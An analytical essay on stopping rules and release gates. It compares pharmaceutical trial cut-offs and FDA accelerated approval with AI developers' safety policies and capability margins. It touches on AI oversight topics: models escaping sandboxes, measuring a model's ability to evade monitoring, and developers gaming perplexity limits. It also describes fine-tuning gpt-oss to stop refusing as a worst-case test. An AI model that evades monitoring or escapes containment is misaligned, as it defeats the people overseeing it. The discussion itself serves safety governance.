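where *u* is how uncertain the project still is. If a rival's failure lowers the public estimate from 40% to 20%, a company with *u* = 0.8 lowers *p* by 16 percentage points, but a company with *u* = 0.3 lowers it by only 6. It can therefore be sensible for a company with plenty of its own data to react less. But a company that has become too attached to its project would also react less, and it can always say that its own data are better.

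AI developers often use similar methods, so they could learn from each other's failures. A gate rule could require a fresh review whenever another developer reports that a comparable model escaped its sandbox or that a comparable safeguard failed. This would bring in evidence that the launch team neither produced nor chose, but the rule depends on developers publishing their failures. Drug companies, by comparison, have to register their trials publicly, and investors and competitors follow the results closely.

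### When stopping is the mistake

More stopping is not always better. *Do strict decision criteria hamper productivity in the pharmaceutical industry?* (2021) argues that companies set the hurdle after phase 2 trials too high and abandon drugs that would have helped patients. These mistakes are hard to see because nobody runs the phase 3 trial that would reveal them.

Part of the argument is about regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. A phase 2 trial measures a drug's true effect plus some random error. If *m* is the average true effect among comparable drugs and *x* is the trial result, the best estimate of this drug's true effect is, under standard assumptions (both quantities follow a bell curve),

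*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*),

where *r* is the variance of true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error.

Suppose drugs' true effects average 4 points on a symptom scale with a standard deviation of 3, and the trial's error also has a standard deviation of 3. Then *r* = 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5. A drug that scores 10 in its trial probably has a true effect of around 7, and one that scores −2 probably has a true effect of around 1. The most extreme results are partly due to luck, good or bad. Companies often notice the good luck, because they retest the winners and get disappointing results, but they rarely notice the bad luck.

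Regression to the mean doesn't by itself justify continuing with a drug that just misses the cut-off. Suppose a company requires a score of 6 and the drug scores 5. That score is still above average, so the best estimate of the drug's true effect is 4.5, which is even further below the cut-off. The better argument for continuing is that the potential payoff may justify the cost. There is about a 24% chance that the true effect is above 6. If phase 3 costs $100 million, a drug that good is worth $600 million and any other is worth nothing, continuing has an expected value of 0.24 × $600 million − $100 million = $44 million.

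The 2021 paper makes this comparison with a much more detailed simulation. The simulation draws a true effect for each drug, adds trial error, applies a cut-off after phase 2, and follows the remaining drugs through phase 3 and onto the market. Projects were often worth most with a fairly lenient cut-off. Requiring the usual 5% significance level could lead companies to drop too many good drugs, as several earlier models had also suggested.

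Lenient cut-offs also harm patients. The paper cites an estimate that more than 800,000 patients a year may join phase 3 trials that fail. Its argument is also about weak evidence that a drug works, not evidence that it is harmful. The simulation assigns a fixed probability to terminations for reasons other than efficacy, which would include safety, and measures a project's value by the company's revenue and costs.

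A lenient gate is easiest to defend when another gate follows it. An AI developer can reasonably continue research on a model with doubtful test results if it keeps the model contained and applies a stricter gate before release. The same leniency at the last gate would expose outsiders to the risk. Regression to the mean also applies to safeguards. If a developer tests ten safeguards and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is probably luck, so the developer should retest that safeguard before relying on it.

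### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The executives in these experiments made one decision under rules the researchers controlled. An AI company's rules have to last for years, and the company can rewrite them in that time. Anthropic has the longest record because it published the first policy of this kind, in September 2023.

The promise to pause was one of the if-then commitments in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which tied each capability level to matching protections. Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

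Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and GovAI traces how it grew. In the original policy, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. With several companies competing at the frontier, that condition could easily be met, so the promise had become much weaker well before Anthropic dropped it.

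In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, its third level of protections, to exclude "sophisticated insiders", roughly staff who had or could get lasting access to the systems that process a model's weights. About a week later, it activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model's risk was low, although it had not shown that the risk was high.

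Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, says people had interpreted the old standard in different ways. Some thought it required protection even against technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. The narrower standard may well have been sensible, but when a company changes a requirement a week before it applies, outsiders can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or weakened a standard it was about to miss.

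Version 3.0 followed in February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic committed to maintaining its existing protections whatever its rivals did. But it turned some stronger measures, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

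The rewrite also removed the threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case" once a model reached this threshold, explaining how the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold for AI research is a model that can compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic replaced some of the old commitments with regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

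Anthropic's main justification was that less careful rivals would set the pace. Karnofsky adds that the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than people had expected. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a long period in which developers cannot show whether a model is safe or dangerous, and thinks a company that paused during it might seem to be raising a false alarm.

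The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced it to add very expensive protections or stop. Karnofsky reports feeling enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He saw no way to secure the weights against state-backed thieves within about two years without something close to a pause.

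Yet Karnofsky also gives the best evidence that strict rules can work. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to certain kinds of misuse without something very like the old policy. Researchers prioritized the necessary filters largely because the policy required results, and departments with other priorities had to help. Karnofsky helped design these policies and works at Anthropic, and there is no comparable company without a policy against which to check his claim. But his account is plausible, and it suggests that a rule works best when its target is difficult but achievable.

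Critics complained that Anthropic had made the promise look more binding than it was. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, while others argue that the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. GovAI's analysis says its two authors also reacted badly at first. They thought that without the promise, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting such risks would cause less alarm than a pause. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

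On reflection, they became more positive about Anthropic dropping its promise. They think that if Anthropic had kept it, the company would have either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more information. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they think it is better to be honest about that than to keep a commitment it won't follow.

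Honesty is a good reason to correct a misleading promise, but an unreliable promise can still be useful, because a company that would be embarrassed to break it has some extra reason to prepare. The argument about rivals also applies only to burdensome commitments. GovAI suggests lighter ones that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for any release above a certain capability level. Fear of falling behind hardly explains why Anthropic left these out.

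### Who should set, judge and change the rule

Anthropic wrote its own stopping rule and weakened it before it forced a stop, which is roughly what one would expect from the example of the executives who wrote their own rules. This is some reason to let someone outside the company set the rule. A law that applied to every developer would also answer the objection that a company shouldn't pause alone. GovAI notes that Anthropic's own logic implies it should be pushing harder for stronger regulation.

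Rule writers need to know what developers can achieve, because an impossible requirement encourages developers to deny that it applies. Making the first consequence of crossing a threshold fairly mild would probably help. Staff will find it easier to admit that a model has crossed one if the result is restricted access and a month of outside testing than if the company must stop training. Harsher consequences could follow if the outside tests confirmed the danger.

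The launch team could help choose the tests and say in advance which results would change its mind, but people with no stake in the launch should judge the results. Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Independent review of those reports is required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do such reviews more widely. GovAI replies that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them.

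Rules also have to change, since some will turn out to be wrong. The worst time to relax one is when a company knows which model it will affect. One safeguard would be to apply stricter rules immediately, but looser rules only to models that have not started their final tests. With this safeguard, Anthropic could still have published version 3.0, which mainly loosened requirements for capability levels that the company did not think its models had reached. The May 2025 change would have come too late for Opus 4, so Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard, delay the model or publicly invoke its exception.

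Nobody has tested such a waiting period at an AI company, and it would sometimes keep a bad rule in force. Karnofsky worries that the old policy's focus on stolen weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security work. If he is right, each month of delay in correcting the rule would have left the company less secure in other ways. A company could reduce this risk by allowing an earlier change when an outside reviewer agrees in writing that the old rule is doing harm.

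## How much margin should a gate leave for capabilities not yet found?

Even a stopping rule that everybody follows will fail if the model is more capable than its test results showed. A gate can allow for this by setting a safety margin and refusing some models that are still below the capability threshold. The size of the margin should depend on how much the tests missed and how much the model will gain before the next test. If the developer can't take the release back, there may be no useful next test, and waiting for more evidence becomes much more attractive.

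### The margin condition

Let *M* be the capability that testers measured and *T* the capability threshold. Let *s* be the elicitation shortfall, meaning how many times more capable the model already is than the test showed. Let *g* be the expected growth before the next assessment, from fine-tuning, new tools and other post-training enhancements. The model should pass only if

*M* × *s* × *g* < *T*.

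With a shortfall of 2 and growth of 5, *M* has to be below *T*/10. A gate that allowed anything up to *T* could pass a model that reaches ten times the threshold by the next test.

The condition needs a scale on which multiplying makes sense, such as compute-equivalent gain, which converts an improvement into extra training computation. Benchmark percentages don't work because a model that scores 60% can't score ten times higher. If danger begins at the level of a model trained with 100 units of computation, a gate with a tenfold margin passes only models that perform like one trained with fewer than 10 units.

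Nobody knows *s* or *g* exactly, so using the best guess for each isn't very safe. If 2 and 5 are median estimates, a model just under the limit has roughly an even chance of ending up over the threshold. Suppose the testers also see a 10% chance that *s* is above 4 and a 10% chance that *g* is above 15. Multiplying those bad cases gives 60, which is too pessimistic, because both are unlikely to happen together. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 10% chance that the product exceeds

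10 × exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 37.

A developer who wants to be 90% sure therefore needs a margin of about 37, not 10. A margin that large would hold back many harmless models, so reducing the uncertainty is worthwhile.

Testing more often also reduces the margin a gate needs. If capability grows fivefold in six months at a steady rate, it grows by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2 in three months. With the same twofold shortfall, the required margin is then about 4.5.

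### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a numerical margin. The company would test a model in training after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better training methods), and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and agent software. It aimed to design the tests to trigger while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the level that worried the company. Because this buffer was larger than the gap between tests, training could continue during testing.

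The buffer left little room for other errors. Suppose a model was just below the alarm level, at *T*/6, and Anthropic then trained it with four times the effective compute. At the next test it would be at 4*T*/6, or two-thirds of the threshold. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for anything the tests had missed, so a twofold elicitation shortfall would put the model over the threshold.

Post-training enhancements could use up the buffer without further training. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance on at least one benchmark by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would. One fivefold gain fits within a sixfold buffer, but two that multiply produce a 25-fold gain. Even if the second enhancement helped much less after the first, a further gain of just over 20% would exceed the buffer.

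In its October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might later need quantitative predictions.

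The same review's change from testing every three months to every six should lower *s*, because testers get more time, but it raises *g*. If capability grows fivefold in six months, even lowering *s* from 2 to 1 (perfect elicitation) would raise the required margin from about 4.5 to 5. But if capability grows by only 50%, lowering *s* from 2 to 1.2 would reduce the margin from about 2.4 to 1.8. Anthropic may well have been right to test less often, but it couldn't have shown this without an estimate of growth, which it said it couldn't make.

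By February 2026 Anthropic was also having trouble with *M*. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This replaces the numerical margin with a rule that if the company can't confidently rule out the capability, it does some of the work that the threshold would require. Such a rule is much easier to accept when the work is a report than when it is security against state-backed thieves.

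### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can replace part of the guesswork with a measurement by making its model as dangerous as it can before release. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned the model to stop refusing and then to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing time, but without the skill and computation to build a comparable model from scratch.

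They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. The two did about equally well on average on a set of outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss did worse than o3.

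Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but its lead over DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking was mostly small or within the margin of error. They concluded that the release might add a little to open models' biological capabilities without substantially advancing them. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release the weights.

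Testing only the version meant for release would have been very misleading. On one biology test, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. But even the fine-tuned version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Spending more computation on each answer didn't help in the two biology tests where the team tried it, which is some evidence that they were close to the limit of what the methods of the time could elicit.

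The comparison with other open models was probably a little unfair to gpt-oss, because the team didn't fine-tune those models and so underestimated their worst case. The comparison with o3 was too favorable to gpt-oss. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and withdraw the model, so an open-weight model with the same capabilities is more dangerous. The study also left out self-improvement, OpenAI's third category of severe risk, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold there.

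The "little extra" standard also has a weakness when many developers use it. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the best existing one, every release looks minor. But after ten releases, the best open model is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as capable as the one at the start, even though nobody approved a 63% increase. A gate can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed threshold, as the team did indirectly through o3.

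Fine-tuning before release mainly reduces *s*. It is less useful for estimating *g*, because an attacker in 2027 can use methods that nobody had in 2025. For a hosted model, *g* has to cover only the months until the next assessment. Open weights can't be recalled if a later assessment finds a problem, so *g* has to cover the rest of the model's useful life.

### When waiting is worth the cost

A developer can't test future methods, so it may do better to wait and see what turns up. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Suppose the developer waits *w* months and loses benefits worth *V* each month. The release has a hidden danger with probability *p*, and if the danger exists, waiting reveals it with probability *q*. If waiting doesn't reveal the danger, the released model does harm at a rate of *h* per month for *d* months, until somebody recalls it.

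If the developer releases now, the expected harm is *phd*. If it waits, it pays *Vw*, and the expected harm falls to *p*(1 − *q*)*hd*, because it avoids the harm whenever the danger comes to light in time. Waiting is therefore better if

*pqhd* > *Vw*.

Take *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.5, *h* = 100, *V* = 10 and *w* = 3. The developer then loses 30 in value by waiting. If it can recall the model within a month, waiting prevents an expected harm of 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 × 1 = 2.5, so it should release the model. If the same model is just as dangerous but nobody can recall it, and it does harm for 36 months, waiting prevents an expected harm of 90, so the developer should wait.

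Waiting three months breaks even when the harm would otherwise last 12 months. If recall takes one month, waiting would be a mistake even if it were certain to reveal the danger, because it would prevent an expected harm of 5 at a loss of 30. If the harm would last 36 months, waiting is worthwhile when it has more than a one-in-six chance of revealing the danger.

A company can't count on a short recall time just because its model is hosted. The recall time includes noticing the harm, working out its cause and deciding to act, as well as switching off the servers. With rofecoxib, those first three steps took Merck four and a half years. If they took as long for a model, *d* would be 54 months and waiting would prevent an expected harm of 135.

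The model leaves out several things that can change the answer:

- **Harm that would happen anyway.** If people can already download a similar model, *h* should include only the additional harm. If 80% of the harm would happen regardless, *h* falls to 20, and waiting prevents 18 even without a recall. The developer should then release. This is why the comparison between gpt-oss and other open models matters so much.
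- **False alarms.** Waiting might also produce evidence that makes a safe model look dangerous. If this happens to 10% of safe models, and wrongly cancelling a release costs 200, it adds 0.95 × 0.1 × 200 = 19 to the cost of waiting. The total of 49 is still well below 90.
- **Uneven harm.** Because copies of a model share their weaknesses, most of the harm might occur in the first week after somebody finds a working attack. A one-month recall would then come too late, and some damage continues after a recall anyway.
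- **Partial release.** A developer can earn some of *V* while it waits, by giving selected partners access or by hosting the model before releasing the weights. If hosting reduces the monthly cost of waiting from 10 to 2, three months cost only 6.

The hardest number to estimate is *q*. A three-month wait could reveal a lot if outside experts spend it attacking the model, but may reveal very little if nobody outside the company uses it. A developer that wants to justify waiting should therefore say what it expects to learn. The calculation also includes everyone's gains and losses, not just the company's.

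### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot had to make this kind of decision in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model through its own apps and servers on October 23 and planned to publish the weights by November 4. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The company didn't want the release to push the limits of what freely available models could do.

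Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved its score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it, so Moonshot achieved its stated aim, at least on this test. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor, K3, which would otherwise have been about 57 percentage points. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

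Removing data doesn't reliably remove a capability. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology-related data in gpt-oss's early training, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data had no such cut. Someone with the weights may also be able to train the missing skill back in. The most useful figure for a gate would therefore be K3.1 Pro's score after a determined effort to restore its hacking ability, which could be well above the 81%.

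The previous model, K3, shows how far an open-weight model can improve after release. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. So the same underlying model went from 33.3% to 90.5% on the hacking test when Moonshot left the cyberattack data in. Anyone who had approved K3's weights based on the lower score would have needed a very large margin to allow for that gain. Few outsiders could pay for as much extra training, but K3's weights are available to those who can.

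In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, American and British government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Britain's AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading models. It warned that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

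That lag has some value. If the leading closed models acquire a dangerous skill several months before the open ones, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws first. Publishing the weights later would extend this period. Moonshot planned to leave at most twelve days between hosting K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, though it may have had ordinary practical reasons for the gap. With the waiting model's numbers and no recall for 36 months, a twelve-day delay loses about 4 units, so it is worthwhile if it has more than about a 2% chance of revealing the danger. A longer delay could easily be worthwhile too if people used the time to look for problems.

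### Should developers measure perplexity instead?

Tests for hacking or biological skills can't warn of a dangerous capability that nobody has thought to test for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a more general measure based on how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

The calculation uses the model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. For each token, take the probability *p*ᵢ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, over *N* tokens is

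*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *n* = *N*, and the perplexity is e raised to the power *L*. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, *L* is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the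 proposal at length.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the proposal and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three problems with using it as a limit: it doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) summarises these objections.

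The evidence for the first objection is strong. 凤凰网科技 and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give the losses and overall capability scores of some older OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The Kimi models are a more worrying example. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so a measure taken after pretraining would presumably give both the same value, even though one solved 33.3% of the hacking tasks and the other 81%.

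Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued (95% interval 35% to 75%). By this estimate, a cap would at most halve the pace. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to closed models, especially if a cap led developers to put all their effort into post-training.

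OpenAI's history suggests the share can be higher. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

A developer can also fairly easily make a model's perplexity look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish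 from ordinary changes in training. Kaplan thinks a developer could avoid the limit this way with almost no downside.

Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Ivanov used a measure that doesn't depend on how the model splits text. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared set of test data.

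Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning is more about safety than measurement. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to compensate with more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Developers could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then advance very quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit were relaxed.

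The two sides are closer than these objections suggest. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity ignores advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and he proposed other measurements alongside it. Kaplan wants to add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much of that research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit on its own if a reasonable third party administered it, because they want development to slow down and think others could improve the standard later.

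Unlike a limit on development, however, a deployment gate has to judge a particular model for a particular use. Kaplan's objection is decisive there, so perplexity can't replace a direct measurement of hacking ability as *M*. Perplexity is more useful for estimating how soon a much stronger model will arrive, but recent data show why a developer shouldn't rely on past trends for that. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data, which came from its own code. Ivanov found that the choice between code and other text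 made little difference for open models.

If the acceleration is real, a developer that scheduled its tests in January 2026 based on the rate of progress over the previous three years would have spaced them too far apart. It could avoid this by testing whenever log-perplexity fell by a fixed amount. With a step of 0.02, it would have tested about every eleven months at the old rate and about every seven weeks at the new one, without having to predict the change. Anthropic's fourfold rule worked in much the same way. To catch a case like K3.1 Pro, the developer would also need to test again after a large increase in post-training.

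## Can approval be conditional on evidence still to come?

Holding a product back until all the evidence is in keeps it from people who could have benefited in the meantime. Conditional approval is meant to avoid this by letting use begin at once, but the permission lapses, or the regulator can withdraw it, unless specified further evidence arrives. American regulators have approved drugs on these terms since 1992. Later trials have confirmed most of the cancer approvals, but regulators have found it much harder to enforce the conditions than to set them.

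### Selling a drug before the proof arrives

It can take years to show that a drug helps patients live longer. During the AIDS crisis the FDA therefore created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug after showing an effect on a surrogate measure, which is quicker to observe and "reasonably likely" to predict the real benefit. For cancer drugs the surrogate is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must still run a confirmatory trial to check the benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants regular approval. If it fails, the company can withdraw the drug, or the FDA can do so after a public hearing. According to the FDA's *Project Confirm*, this route has given cancer patients access to drugs a median of 3.1 years sooner.

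The conditions can be specific. The FDA's *Ongoing* lists cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation. Its entry for one lung cancer drug specifies the trial, the final survival results required from it, and a date, July 31, 2026.

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) tracks 167 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. (A drug can have several approvals, one for each use.) By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still pending. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit, 10 were over concerns about safety or efficacy, and 9 were because no confirmatory data ever appeared.

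The original trials had a median of 130 patients. If a trial of that size records no cases of a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 43, by the rule of three. The small size of these trials may partly explain why Downing's team found roughly twice the rate of later safety events among drugs with accelerated approval.

Many confirmatory trials also finish late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* found that, for approvals between 2012 and 2021, companies missed the agreed deadline for more than half of the trials. In an extreme case reported by BioWorld, the maker of the lymphoma drug Folotyn expected in 2023 to deliver the final report in 2030, more than two decades after approval.

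Some delays are hard to avoid. Patients may not want to risk getting a placebo in a trial when their doctor can prescribe the drug itself. But a company can also have a financial reason to go slowly. Suppose a drug earns *R* a month under accelerated approval, regular approval would add *u* a month, and the trial will fail with probability *f*. Finishing one month later changes the company's expected income by

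*fR* − (1 − *f*)*u*.

The first term is the gain from an extra month of selling a drug that doesn't work, and the second is the loss from a month without the bonus for one that does. If *R* is $10 million and *u* is $1 million, delay is profitable whenever *f* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Among the cancer approvals that had either succeeded or failed by 2024, 23% had failed.

Companies with the weakest drugs gain the most from delaying confirmatory trials. Consistent with this, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete those trials soonest, though this may also be because good drugs produce clear results faster. The paper recommends treating a late trial as a warning sign.

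### Twelve years of Makena

The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature births, in 2011. The evidence was a placebo-controlled trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In 2019, the confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit.

The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, and the company asked for a hearing. MDedge's *FDA withdraws approval of Makena* dates the hearing to October 2022 and the final decision to April 2023. Doctors could still prescribe the drug for about four years after the trial that was meant to confirm its benefit.

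Covis, Makena's last owner, repeatedly tried to keep the drug on sale while running more studies (Fortune, 2023). According to BioPharma Dive, it also argued that without Makena, women at high risk would have no approved treatment and would turn to versions of the same hormone mixed by individual pharmacies. The lack of alternatives is a poor reason to keep selling a drug that apparently doesn't work, though it is a good reason to tolerate side effects in one that does. The argument about pharmacy-mixed versions resembles the one AI developers make about rivals.

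The main problem was that Makena stayed on sale until the FDA had won the argument. Every extra study, hearing and appeal gave the company more time to sell it.

### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The law also requires companies to report their progress every six months and gives the FDA a clearer and faster withdrawal procedure. It did not cover Makena, because it excluded withdrawals that the FDA had already begun.

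Starting the confirmatory trial early should help, because a conditional approval needs a prompt answer whether the result is good or bad. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that conversion to full approval took an average of three years if the trial was already running at approval and 4.9 years if it started later. Among approvals that ended in withdrawal, Tibau and colleagues found a median time of 3.8 years with an early start and 7.3 years with a later one. Companies may start trials earlier for drugs they believe in, so the early start may not explain the whole gap. An early start also didn't clearly predict whether a drug would succeed, since that association disappeared after a correction for multiple comparisons.

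The FDA seems to have become stricter about companies starting confirmatory trials before approval. Premier Research, a contract research firm, describes an application that the FDA turned down because the confirmatory part of the trial hadn't started enrolling patients. Pink Sheet quoted the agency's head of oncology as saying "that ain't happening anymore" about companies that wanted to wait for approval before starting the trial.

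Withdrawal may also have become faster. The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a myeloma drug whose confirmatory trial had found more deaths among patients taking it. The agency proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its decision about seven months later. But the company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States, so it had less to lose than Covis.

The growing number of withdrawals is weaker evidence that the law worked. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) cites an analysis in which 17 of the 23 cancer withdrawals up to April 2023 had happened in the previous three years. Most of those 17 came before the law, and many followed a 2021 FDA review of several cancer drugs. A proper before-and-after comparison will take years, because many trials for drugs approved since 2022 are still running.

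Congress could have gone further. As introduced, the Accelerated Approval Integrity Act would have automatically ended an accelerated approval after five years without confirmation, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. The company would then have had no reason to delay its trial past the deadline, because the approval would already have ended.

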